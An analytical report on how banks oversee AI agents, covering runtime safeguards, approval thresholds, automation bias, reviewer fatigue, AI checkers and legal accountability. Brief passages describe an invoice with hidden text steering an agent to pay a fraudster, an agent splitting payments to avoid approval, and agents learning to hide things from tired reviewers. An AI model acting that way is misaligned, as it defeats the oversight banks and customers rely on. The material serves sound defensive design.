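CNA reports that the changes from the draft include risk-based approval triggers and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The draft already recommended approval "at appropriate checkpoints", but clear triggers still matter because they make it harder for a firm to let the agent decide when approval is needed. A model may misread an invoice with high confidence and therefore not request approval. A rule based on facts outside the model, such as the amount or a change of account number, applies regardless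 of the model's confidence.

The FSB dropped the phrase "synthetic employees". The comparison had some use, since agents, like staff, need an identity and limited access rights. But an employee who receives an odd instruction may ask a colleague about it, and fear of dismissal deters some employees from acting dishonestly. Copies of one agent are also more likely than employees to make the same mistake at the same time. GFMA had objected to the phrase in its reply of 21 July and wanted firms to focus on being able to trace what an agent did and hold someone accountable for it.

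GFMA generally supports the practices but asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight "in all circumstances". It argues that, for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work better than manual reviews that add nothing. It also argues that regulators should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists.

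Having an employee approve every file adds little when a tool only sorts internal documents. Approval matters more when the output of a low-risk tool feeds a high-risk decision, as when a summary of a borrower's accounts goes to the credit committee. If the summary omits a loan, the bank could lose millions, even though the tool looks like an internal productivity aid. An institution therefore has to rate the risk of each use by the decisions its output informs.

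GFMA notes that the draft relies on materiality throughout without defining it, and approves of this because it thinks firms are best placed to work out their own approach. Firms do know their own business best, but they also save money whenever they rate a use as low risk. A risk-based trigger is therefore of limited value if nobody outside the business unit checks the rating. GFMA would let business units test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line of defence, a bank's separate risk and compliance functions.

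GFMA wanted the FSB's guidance to also cover continuous monitoring while an agent is running. It argued that approval before launch is not enough for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards.

### Singapore's checks at the moment of action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with a group of financial institutions and fintechs to publish *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a framework for safeguards that apply while an AI agent is working ("runtime"). A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes it as a shift from static oversight of models to controls at the point where a system acts.

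SAFR is based on the premise that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice, according to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards*. SAFR therefore uses governance checkpoints to keep each agent within mandates, policies and risk limits that the institution has set in advance. The framework covers authorisation, assessment before execution, when people become involved, and records. A hypothetical agent that renews a bank's software licences can illustrate each of these.

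Authorisation determines what the agent may do. The bank might let it renew existing licences for up to $2,000 each, but not buy new products. Assessment happens after the agent proposes an action and before it acts. If the agent proposes to renew a licence for $1,800, software checks that the licence exists, the price is within the limit, and the department still has money in its budget.

The framework also covers when to activate human oversight, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. The licence agent might have to consult a person when a price has risen by more than a fifth since last year, even if it remains below $2,000. Finally, the institution keeps records of each decision. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says these are meant to support review, accountability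 and repair when outcomes differ from what the institution intended. If the agent renews a licence that nobody uses, the record should show whether the data were wrong or the rules didn't require the agent to check for use.

Software can check every action, while staff may manage to check only a sample. But software can only apply rules that someone has written. For example, an agent that renews an unused licence at the usual price passes every check above. Runtime checks therefore reduce the number of actions people have to review, but someone still has to look for mistakes that break no rule.

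SAFR is a proposal that banks in Singapore do not have to follow. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of MAS's supervisory expectations, and that it does not signal future rules.

### Checks at several points, and central banks' own guidance

The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that develops common rules for banks, believes checks belong at several points in a chain of steps. Adding checks reduces the share of errors that get through. If each of *k* independent checks catches a share *c* of the errors that reach it, a share (1 − *c*)ᵏ gets through all of them. For example, if each check catches 70% of errors, one check lets through 30% and three let through 2.7%.

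Checks that rely on the same document tend to miss the same errors, so each check should use different information. For example, one could use the order, another the supplier's stored details and a third the bank statement. An early check also saves work because it stops an error before other steps build on it.

The BIS's Consultative Group on Risk Management, whose members come from central banks in the Americas, published *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* in January 2025, when agents were barely in use. Its advice is mostly organisational, such as setting up an AI committee with members from several disciplines and keeping an inventory of AI tools. An inventory matters because a central bank cannot limit or stop an agent that it does not know it has. Unknown agents become more likely as staff build their own with tools that need little or no programming.

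GFMA asked the FSB to present inventories as an example of good practice and let each firm decide their scope and detail. That seems reasonable for tools that only draft text. But for an agent that can change records, it takes little work to list its identifier, its permissions and the name of someone who can switch it off.

### Sorting the actions of a supplier-payments agent

Suppose a bank receives 300 supplier invoices a day and uses an agent to prepare the payments. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and adds a payment to the day's batch. It has no access to the payment system. An employee releases the batch at 4 pm.

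The bank sorts the agent's possible actions by value, reversibility and novelty. Value is the money at stake, including later payments that the action affects. Reversibility is how fully the bank could get back to where it was. Novelty depends on whether the supplier, the account or the kind of request is new.

| Action | Value | Reversibility | Novelty | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an invoice with the order | None | Full | Low | Agent alone |
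| Add $1,200 for a known supplier to the batch | Low | Full until release, partial afterwards | Low | Agent alone |
| Add $900 for a new supplier | Low | Full until release, poor afterwards | High | One approval |
| Add $40,000 for a known supplier | High | Full until release, partial afterwards | Low | One approval |
| Add $250,000 for a known supplier | Very high | Full until release, partial afterwards | Low | Two approvals |
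| Email a supplier about a missing order number | None | None | Low | One approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments | Poor once money has moved | High | Forbidden |
| Release the batch | The day's total | Partial | Low | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or create another agent | No clear limit | Uncertain | High | Forbidden |

The least favourable of the three properties determines the rule. If the bank averaged them, a small payment to an unknown account might pass without approval because of its low value, which a fraudster can choose. The email needs approval because nobody can unsend it and it might contain confidential information, though the bank could relax this requirement after some months of harmless drafts.

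To decide where "low" value ends, the bank can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *c* the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, *u* the share of the money that the bank could not recover, and *h* the cost of a review. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile if its value is above

*h* ÷ (*p* × *c* × *u*)

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $4, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments. For known suppliers, one payment in 500 is wrong and the bank would lose half the money. A review is then worth its cost for payments above 4 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8 × 0.5), or $5,000. For new suppliers, one payment in 50 is wrong and the bank would lose 90% of the money, which lowers the threshold to about $280, so it is simpler to review every payment to a new supplier.

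If 240 of the 300 invoices come from known suppliers and are for less than $5,000, people review the other 60. That takes five hours a day, compared with 25 hours for all 300. The saving depends heavily on the estimates, and *c* is the hardest to know. If reviewers catch only 40% of wrong payments, each review is worth half as much and the threshold for known suppliers doubles to $10,000.

The agent needs a daily limit as well as the approval threshold. At just under $5,000 each, 240 payments could add up to almost $1.2 million without anyone looking at an invoice. The employee who releases the batch at 4 pm sees the total but is unlikely to open 240 documents. If these payments usually average $1,000, a daily limit of $300,000 would leave room for a busy day and stop the agent well before $1 million. The program should also add up payments to the same supplier. Otherwise, an agent with the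 goal of finishing quickly could split a $14,000 invoice into three payments to avoid the approval.

The invoice with the hidden text, in which a fraudster claims that a known supplier has changed banks, shows how these rules work. The invoice is for $3,000, so its value does not trigger a review. If the agent tries to change the supplier's stored details, the program blocks the change and alerts an employee. If the agent puts the new account number directly into the payment, the payment counts as new and needs approval because the number does not match the stored one. The employee then phones the supplier on the number in the bank's records, not the one on the invoice.

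A known cleaning company that bills every week for two hours it did not work would pass every rule in the table. The amounts are small, the account is correct, and the delivery record may repeat the hours the company reported. The company has no reason to report the overpayment, so the bank would have to find the error itself, perhaps by asking the building manager about a few invoices each month.

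## How well human review works and what it costs

The approval rules for the supplier-payments agent send 60 invoices a day to people, based on the assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones. The share reviewers actually catch depends on who they are and on their working conditions, and the bank can't work it out from its approval log. If the share is low, human approval mostly adds delay.

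### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent drafts decisions on small business loans, and an employee has to approve each draft before the applicant receives it. A proper review takes five minutes, so the employee can do 84 in a seven-hour day. If 250 drafts arrive in a day, the employee has about 100 seconds for each, which is enough to read the agent's summary but not the applicant's accounts.

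If the agent overlooks an existing loan, the summary will leave it out, so the reviewer needs easy access to the original documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends showing reviewers the system's confidence, the factors behind its recommendation and its known limits when they make a decision. It recommends that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Otherwise, a new reviewer might approve drafts for weeks before seeing an error.

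Reviewers also need authority they can use without harming their careers. They may be formally free to reject any draft, but each rejection means writing down a reason and perhaps arguing with the lending team, while an approval takes one click. A target for cases per hour adds to the pressure to approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing such targets and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. A loan officer who earns a bonus for new lending would be a bad choice, even if they know the customers well.

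### Experiments on automation bias

People accept wrong suggestions partly because correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

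The result about effort is more useful to a bank, because it can redesign a form more easily than it can change what its staff think of AI. If reviewers have to write a paragraph to reject a loan draft but nothing to approve it, the form encourages automation bias. The bank could ask for the same thing in both cases, such as the page of the accounts that supports the decision. However, the result comes from labelling data, a low-stakes task, and may not hold for loan decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

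*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to finance. When a creditor sues over an unpaid debt and the borrower doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default. Somebody still has to check that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. The study compares the accuracy of people working unaided, people with an AI tool and the tool alone:

| What the reviewer checks | People without AI | Tool alone and people using it |
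|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87–88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89–92% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94–95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92–93% |
| Agreement between the request and the complaint | 90% | 91–93% |

The tool clearly improved results overall, despite some automation bias. When its recommendation was wrong, people who had seen it tended to do slightly worse than people who hadn't.

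In an invented example of 100 cases, the tool is wrong in 12. Reviewers working without it get 6 of those 12 right and 72 of the other 88, for a total of 78 correct answers. With the tool, they get 5 of the 12 right and 83 of the 88, for a total of 88 correct answers. They lose one correct answer to automation bias and gain eleven from the tool's help. A bank should probably accept that trade-off, unless the one lost case is a much larger loan than the eleven others.

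People can come to rely on a tool less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky who received a tool's risk assessments. The judges at first adjusted to its recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier practice. A bank could likewise end up paying for a tool whose good advice its staff ignore.

A reviewer who often disagrees with the model isn't necessarily a good one either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines lending systems that flag a model's uncertain predictions for a person to review. If a flagged prediction is that an applicant won't repay and the lender agrees, the flag has achieved nothing. If the prediction is that the applicant will repay and the lender refuses the loan anyway, the applicant is worse off than with no reviewer. When such refusals fall more often on a protected group, the human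 review is a source of discrimination.

In the best of these scenarios, the model has little data on people like the applicant and wrongly rates the applicant as a bad risk, but an experienced lender recognises that the applicant is a good one. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, a small group of decision-makers can judge such cases better than the model, but nobody has worked out how to identify these people in advance.

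### Whether agents wear out their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it, which goes further than the usual warning about automation bias. Their position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

Neither tests nor finished outputs reveal every error, so someone has to follow an AI agent while it works. But the agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. People who approve one request after another stop looking closely at them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

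People who review an AI's work do less of that work themselves and lose track of the case in front of them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, a tired reviewer's approvals count as much as a careful one's. The agent may then learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim but hide more from the reviewer.

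The claim about fatigue is plausible and will be familiar to anyone who has had to approve many permission requests. The evidence that oversight damages people's judgement is weaker. Much of it comes from medicine, software development and writing, and includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and early results on brain activity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. A study that followed bank reviewers for a year and measured how many errors they caught would be far more convincing.

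Banks also differ from the setting that Mitchell and colleagues mainly consider, where one person both uses and oversees an agent. A programmer who wants the software finished has a reason to approve the agent's next step. Under the maker-checker rule, a different person does the review and doesn't have that reason to approve. But the reviewer still has a queue to clear, and checking 200 nearly identical payments in an afternoon is still dull.

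If a bank buys a model and doesn't share its reviewers' decisions with the developer, those decisions can't influence the model's training. The bank's own engineers could still recreate the feedback loop on a small scale by trying several sets of instructions for the agent and keeping whichever gets the most approvals. They would do better to choose the set that produces the fewest errors in cases where they know the right answer.

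Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People using a search engine judge a page, whereas people overseeing an agent have to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. In banking, reviewers may not learn of their mistakes, which they need to do in order to adapt. A reviewer who approves a wrong payment in March may never hear about it if another department discovers the error in June.

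Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs would solve part of the problem, but they point out that users rarely read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Better tools also don't relieve the fatigue of someone in the sixth hour of approving payments. To reduce fatigue, they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and grouping related actions so that a person reviews a complete piece of work. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. This protects the reviewers' independence but means doing much of the work twice, so a bank would probably keep it for large or unusual cases.

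### Measuring how well reviewers do

The most direct way to test human review is to plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a bank plants 50 wrong invoices over several months and its reviewers catch 35, or 70%. Their true catch rate could be from about 55% to 82% (95% confidence interval). To narrow that range much, the bank would need to plant several hundred errors.

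Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A missing account number is easy to invent but also easy to spot, while an invoice for work that was never done can look normal. If the planted errors are too obvious, the bank will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. If there are too many, reviewers may check more carefully than usual. The payment program also has to block every planted invoice that a reviewer approves, so that the bank doesn't pay it.

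Review time is easier to measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. An employee who approves a 40-page loan file in ten seconds has not read it, but a fall from six minutes to four may only mean that the employee has learned where to look. Reviewers may also be paying less attention if they disagree with the agent less often towards the end of a shift, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

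All of this is surveillance of employees, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, if the bank counts opened documents, staff may open them without reading them. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but a reviewer could catch every one by rejecting everything, so the bank also has to count the correct cases that a reviewer rejects.

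The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, suggests evaluating the review checkpoint as well as the reviewer. A bank would record where human intervention catches material problems or changes what the agent was about to do, and where it only adds delay. If a checkpoint has no interventions in a year, it may be useless, or its reviewers may have missed every problem. Planting errors for reviewers to find can help the bank tell which is true.

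### When a review pays for itself

The payment thresholds for the supplier-payments agent come from a comparison that works for any kind of case. On average, a review pays for itself when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review

In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 70% of errors, each error costs the bank €500, and a review takes five minutes and costs €4.

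Reviewing an average case saves 0.01 × 0.7 × €500, or €3.50, but costs €4. Reviewing all 10,000 therefore costs the bank €40,000 and prevents €35,000 in losses. It also takes about 833 hours a month, which is enough work for five or six full-time reviewers.

Now suppose the bank can rank the cases by risk, and the riskiest 1,000 contain 60 of the 100 errors. The error rate among them is 6%, so each review prevents an average loss of 0.06 × 0.7 × €500, or €21. Reviewing all 1,000 takes 83 hours and costs €4,000, and it prevents €21,000 in losses. Among the remaining 9,000 cases, the error rate is about 0.44%. Even a reviewer who caught every error would prevent an average loss of only €2.22 per case, which is less than the €4 each review costs.

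The ranking needs to be only slightly better than random selection. Reviewing the 1,000 cases ranked riskiest covers its cost if they contain at least 12 of the 100 errors, and 1,000 cases drawn at random would contain about ten. The quality of the reviewers matters much more if the bank reviews every case, because that covers its cost only if they catch more than 80% of errors. The test with 50 planted invoices could not show whether they do.

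The simple rule leaves out the harm that reviewers cause by changing correct decisions. If *f* is the share of correct cases that a reviewer wrongly changes and *K* is the cost of each such change, a review gains

error rate × share caught × loss per error − (1 − error rate) × *f* × *K*

With *f* at 2% and *K* at €100, the gain from reviewing an average case falls from €3.50 to about €1.50. For the riskiest 1,000 cases it falls only from €21 to about €19.

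A bank may have to review cases that it would not review under the rule. The law can require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for uses it classes as high-risk. Wei You Pan notes that a checkpoint can also be necessary for audit or accountability, even if reviewers rarely intervene. The rule includes only the bank's own losses, not the customer's. A bank that wrongly refuses a good loan application loses a modest profit, but the applicant may lose a business.

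An average can also hide a rare large loss. Suppose 99 of the 100 errors cost €100 each and one costs €40,100. The average is still €500, but a bank that looked only at the average could spend its reviewers' time on the small errors and miss the large one. If one error could cost €40 million, the bank has to work out whether it would survive the loss, which it can't do by comparing averages.

### What banks pay for oversight

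The best-known estimate of these costs is in *Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey. For an agent that does a customer-service task in banking, it puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of variable running costs and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, at 20% to 25%. McKinsey does not explain how it arrived at these figures, and it advises companies on such projects, so the figures are best treated as an informed estimate for one kind of work.

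If these estimates are roughly right, many banks are trying to cut the wrong cost. Halving the price of tokens would reduce variable costs by 10% to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would reduce them by at least 35%. The cheapest way to halve the cost of oversight is to lower the quality of review. McKinsey instead recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person, and simplifying the reviews that remain.

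McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. In its example, an agent that handles 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or about $2 per extra customer. If oversight makes up the same share of the cost as in customer service, it costs about $1.45 per customer, or between $7 and $15 per reviewed case. That would pay for perhaps ten to twenty minutes of a clerk's time, but much less of a senior risk expert's.

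McKinsey also estimates that agents can reduce the full cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to $10–$30. In its example, two to four teams of people still oversee five to seven agents, so the saving does not depend on removing people from the process.

### Sampling and AI that checks AI

Re-checking a random sample, as in the deal check, can put an upper limit on an agent's error rate. If the rate is 1%, a sample of 300 cases has only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A reviewer who catches every error and finds none in 300 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors would need to find none in about 427 cases to be equally confident.

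Sampling can also protect the bank against a bad risk ranking. If the bank reviews only the cases it considers risky, it learns nothing about the other 9,000. Reviewing a few hundred of those at random would show whether errors have started appearing there, for example after customers begin sending different documents.

An AI system can check every case. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock and bond markets, covered the use of AI to assess other AI in its guidance of 25 May 2026. Some members are experimenting with this practice, which the guidance calls "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The guidance is non-binding and applies to agents as well as to older kinds of AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use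 in capital markets* (2026).

Experiments do not yet show that the method works. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that most members who answered its survey do not use AI in their own monitoring. A few use it to look for anomalies in routine data or scan company filings. Both tasks are easier than judging whether an agent made the right decision.

The invented example shows what a checker might be worth. Suppose the checker costs €0.05 per case, flags half of the errors and 3% of the correct cases, and sends flagged cases to a person. In the less favourable version, it misses most of the kinds of error that the agent misses, and flags only a tenth of the errors.

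| Method for 10,000 cases | Cases people review | Hours of work | Errors stopped | Cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 833 | 70 | €40,000 | €35,000 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 42 | €4,000 | €21,000 |
| Review a random 427 | 427 | 36 | 3 | €1,708 | €1,500 |
| AI checker, half of errors flagged | 347 | 29 | 35 | €1,888 | €17,500 |
| AI checker, a tenth of errors flagged | 307 | 26 | 7 | €1,728 | €3,500 |

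A good checker does almost as well as the risk ranking with about a third of the work. A poor one stops few errors but looks much the same to the people who read its alerts, because it sends them 307 cases instead of 347. The bank can tell the two apart only by testing the checker on cases with known errors, as it does with human reviewers.

Checks that require no judgement, such as whether a total adds up, don't need a model, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating them.

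### Limits set in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should set limits before an agent starts, as the manager does in the deal check. They would write down the rules, limits and values the agent has to follow, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. After the agent has run, they would inspect the logs and revise what they wrote.

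Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she had to approve every reply, the agent would save her little work. A monthly review of the totals would not show her that the agent had mentioned unpublished results to a journalist. She could instead forbid it to discuss unpublished work and require it to refer all journalists to her.

Managers already oversee people in roughly this way, by agreeing on goals and checking results. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent lacks an employee's unwritten knowledge of the job, so the institution has to spell out its expectations. Doing so requires a lot of writing, and the institution will get some of it wrong.

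Oversight of an AI agent can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. Suppose a bank wants its AI loan agent to refer applicants in financial difficulty to a person. Specification fails if the written rule omits applicants who have just lost their jobs. Translation fails if the rule is right but the agent's instructions express it badly. Compliance fails if the agent ignores a clear instruction, and inspection fails if nobody reads the log that shows this.

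Baum and colleagues present this as an addition to human review, but some financial firms would like it to replace more of the review. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* reports that firms at Bank of England round tables in February 2026 said agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that the firms urged a shift to testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Their point about speed is reasonable, but they would also save most of the cost that McKinsey describes.

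Banks can combine human review with limits set in advance. The Asian Banker describes an example from the FSB's June draft in which an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and staff approve every rule before it goes live. The system builds on monitoring that processes more than 80 million signals a day, too many for any team to review, but staff can review the far smaller number of rules.

Reviewing a proposed rule is also worth much more than reviewing one transaction. Suppose a bad rule would wrongly block 2,000 customers' cards and cost the bank €20,000. If 1% of proposed rules are that bad and a reviewer catches 70% of them, each review saves the bank €140 on average, enough to pay for nearly three hours of work at the rate in the earlier example.

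The bank says the system helped create or update three quarters of its card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% from the same half of the previous year. Other changes may have contributed to that fall. The figures don't include how many proposed rules staff rejected, so it is hard to say how much human approval added.

### A well-built agent or an inattentive approver

Shew argues in *AI copilot vs autonomous agent* that, because of automation bias, a well-built agent is often safer in finance than a copilot whose suggestions a person approves. Shew leads brand and advocacy at Gradient Labs, which sells such agents to banks and lenders.

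She is partly right, because approvers do stop checking, especially when volume is high. Her example is an AI-written reply that tells a customer their account is under investigation for fraud. Sending it can be a crime in the UK, called tipping off. A tired employee may approve that reply at the end of a shift, while an automatic check for such disclosures runs on every message. Gradient Labs says its agents have more than 20 checks of this kind and refer difficult cases to people.

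Gradient Labs also reports higher customer satisfaction than human teams achieve, and says its agents resolve about 60% of cases on the first day and 80% to 90% later. These figures are weak evidence of safety. A case can count as resolved when the customer has received a wrong answer and doesn't know it. Shew does not give the more relevant number, which is how many harmful errors reach customers under each arrangement.

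The comparison is also uneven because a bank can put automatic checks on a copilot too. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies, 20 of them wrong, and automatic checks stop 60% of the wrong ones. An inattentive approver catches 10% of the remaining errors, and an attentive one catches 80%. The system can also pick out 100 difficult cases that contain half of the errors left after the checks.

| Arrangement | Wrong replies that reach customers |
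|---|---|
| Copilot without checks, inattentive approver | 18 |
| Agent with checks | 8 |
| Copilot with checks, inattentive approver | 7.2 |
| Agent with checks that refers the 100 difficult cases to an attentive reviewer | 4.8 |
| Copilot with checks, approver attentive on the 100 difficult cases and inattentive on the rest | 4.4 |

Shew's claim holds if the copilot has no checks, with 18 wrong replies from the copilot and 8 from the agent. It also holds if both have checks but only the agent picks out difficult cases. If the copilot has checks and picks out difficult cases too, it is slightly safer than the agent. The improvement therefore comes from the checks and the sorting, and removing the approver does not improve safety. The table assumes that the agent can only send replies. If it can also issue refunds, its mistakes could cost more than the copilot's.

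An agent saves the time a person would spend approving replies. In the last row of the table, the approver clicks through 900 routine replies to stop an average of 0.4 errors. At ten seconds each, that takes two and a half hours and costs €120 at the earlier rate, or €300 for each error stopped. That is too much to pay to prevent a wrong answer about branch opening hours, but very little to prevent a criminal offence. Shew concedes that copilots suit low-volume, ambiguous work. A bank could reasonably let an agent answer routine questions but require a person to approve any reply about an account under investigation.

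## Who is accountable when an agent acts

If nobody approves an agent's routine decisions, it is less clear who is accountable for a wrong one. Suppose Maria asks her bank for a €15,000 loan. An agent reads her documents, runs the bank's credit-scoring model, applies the lending policy and, two minutes later, sends her a refusal that no employee has seen. The agent counted a car loan she had paid off in June as outstanding, because it missed the lender's closing letter on the last page of a scan.

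The agent can't answer for this itself. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites statements by the Law Commission that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Maria's complaint is against the bank. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises India's banks. Its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft from June, makes a bank accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, whether it built or bought the model.

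Behind the bank's name are several people and one other company, each of whom made a decision that contributed to the refusal.

| Who | What they decided | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | That the agent was ready for use | The bank |
| Process owner | What the agent reads, when it refers a case and how staff check its work | The bank |
| Senior manager | Staff, money and priorities for lending | The board and, in the UK, the regulator |
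| Board | How much risk the bank accepts from its models | Shareholders and the bank's supervisor |
| Supplier | How its model works and when it changes | The bank, under a contract |

The approver here released the agent for use but never saw Maria's application. If the test files contained no long scans, the approver could have asked for some. The RBI's draft requires someone independent of a model's developers, owners and users to validate it, and the board's risk committee to approve any model in the highest risk tier. The approver of an important lending agent may therefore be a committee of directors.

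The process owner could probably have prevented this refusal most easily, for example by having the agent send applicants a list of their debts to confirm before it refuses them. The senior manager would not normally choose such details, but decides whether the lending department has enough people to re-check a sample of refusals. The board is even further removed from the refusal, but would be more accountable if it had approved a fast rollout after reading that the agent often missed pages.

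The supplier made the model that missed the letter, and the bank may be able to recover some money from it if the contract allows, but Maria does not have to wait for them to settle that. In *Building AI The Right Way*, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) interprets the FCA's position to be that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. The RBI's draft requires a bank to validate a bought model itself, even if the supplier provides a certificate, and to secure technical documentation and audit rights in the contract. If the supplier won't disclose enough about an AI model, the bank has to reduce the resulting risk, for instance by limiting how it uses the model.

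Several of these people can be at fault for the same refusal. If the supplier's model reads scans badly, an owner who knew that and left the agent running is still at fault.

### When an employee signs a copilot's draft

If a copilot drafts the same refusal and Daniel, a loan officer, signs it, Maria's position hardly changes, because the bank has still refused her over a debt she doesn't have. The FCA's October 2026 publication on AI covers tools that staff use to support decisions as well as systems that act alone, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

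The bank's internal investigation starts with why the bank let a system refuse people without human review if an agent made the decision, and with what Daniel read if he was using a copilot. Daniel had the documents and the authority to disagree, so if he had time to open the last page and didn't, the mistake is partly his. But if his manager gave him 250 drafts a day, the manager bears much of the responsibility.

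Mills describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work, and asks how well the UK's rules on senior managers would cope with each:

| Role of the person | What the AI does | How well the rules work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Effectively |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Effectively |
| Consultant | Recommends, while the person decides | Effectively, though the person may have to challenge the output |
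| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Accountability stays clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

Daniel is formally in the third row, but if he signs every draft without reading it, a court may disregard his signature. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on the score.

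Tracing an error to whoever signed can also lead the bank to the wrong cause. Suppose the copilot misses closing letters in 40 applications because of a fault in how it reads scans, and eight loan officers sign five each. The bank could find the fault by comparing the 40 files, but if it reviews each officer separately, it will see only eight careless people. The officers should perhaps have noticed the errors, but retraining them would not fix the copilot.

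### Which rules are binding

The main texts on human responsibility for AI in finance differ a good deal in legal force.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Yes | Yes, since it applies whatever technology a firm uses |
| FCA publication of October 2026 | No new rules, but it explains existing ones that bind | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
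| US model-risk guidance of April 2026 | No | No |
| RBI draft of June 2026 | No | Not by name, but it covers all AI models |

The UK regime requires firms to name a senior manager for each key area of the business and to set out that person's responsibilities in a document. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in that area. To punish a manager for failing to do so, a regulator must show under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not do what someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do. Maria's refusal alone would be very unlikely to meet that test, but three thousand similar refusals might if the manager had seen a report on missed pages in March and done nothing by September.

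How much a manager must do about an agent is still fairly unclear. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a UK parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA partly responded in its publication of 19 October. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises the publication as saying that managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas and seek expert help where they need it, and that human oversight should not be a box-ticking exercise. The FCA found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that staff had no clear route for raising risks when they emerged.

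According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm should be able to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. This test is useful, but it gives the accountable person little practical guidance. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

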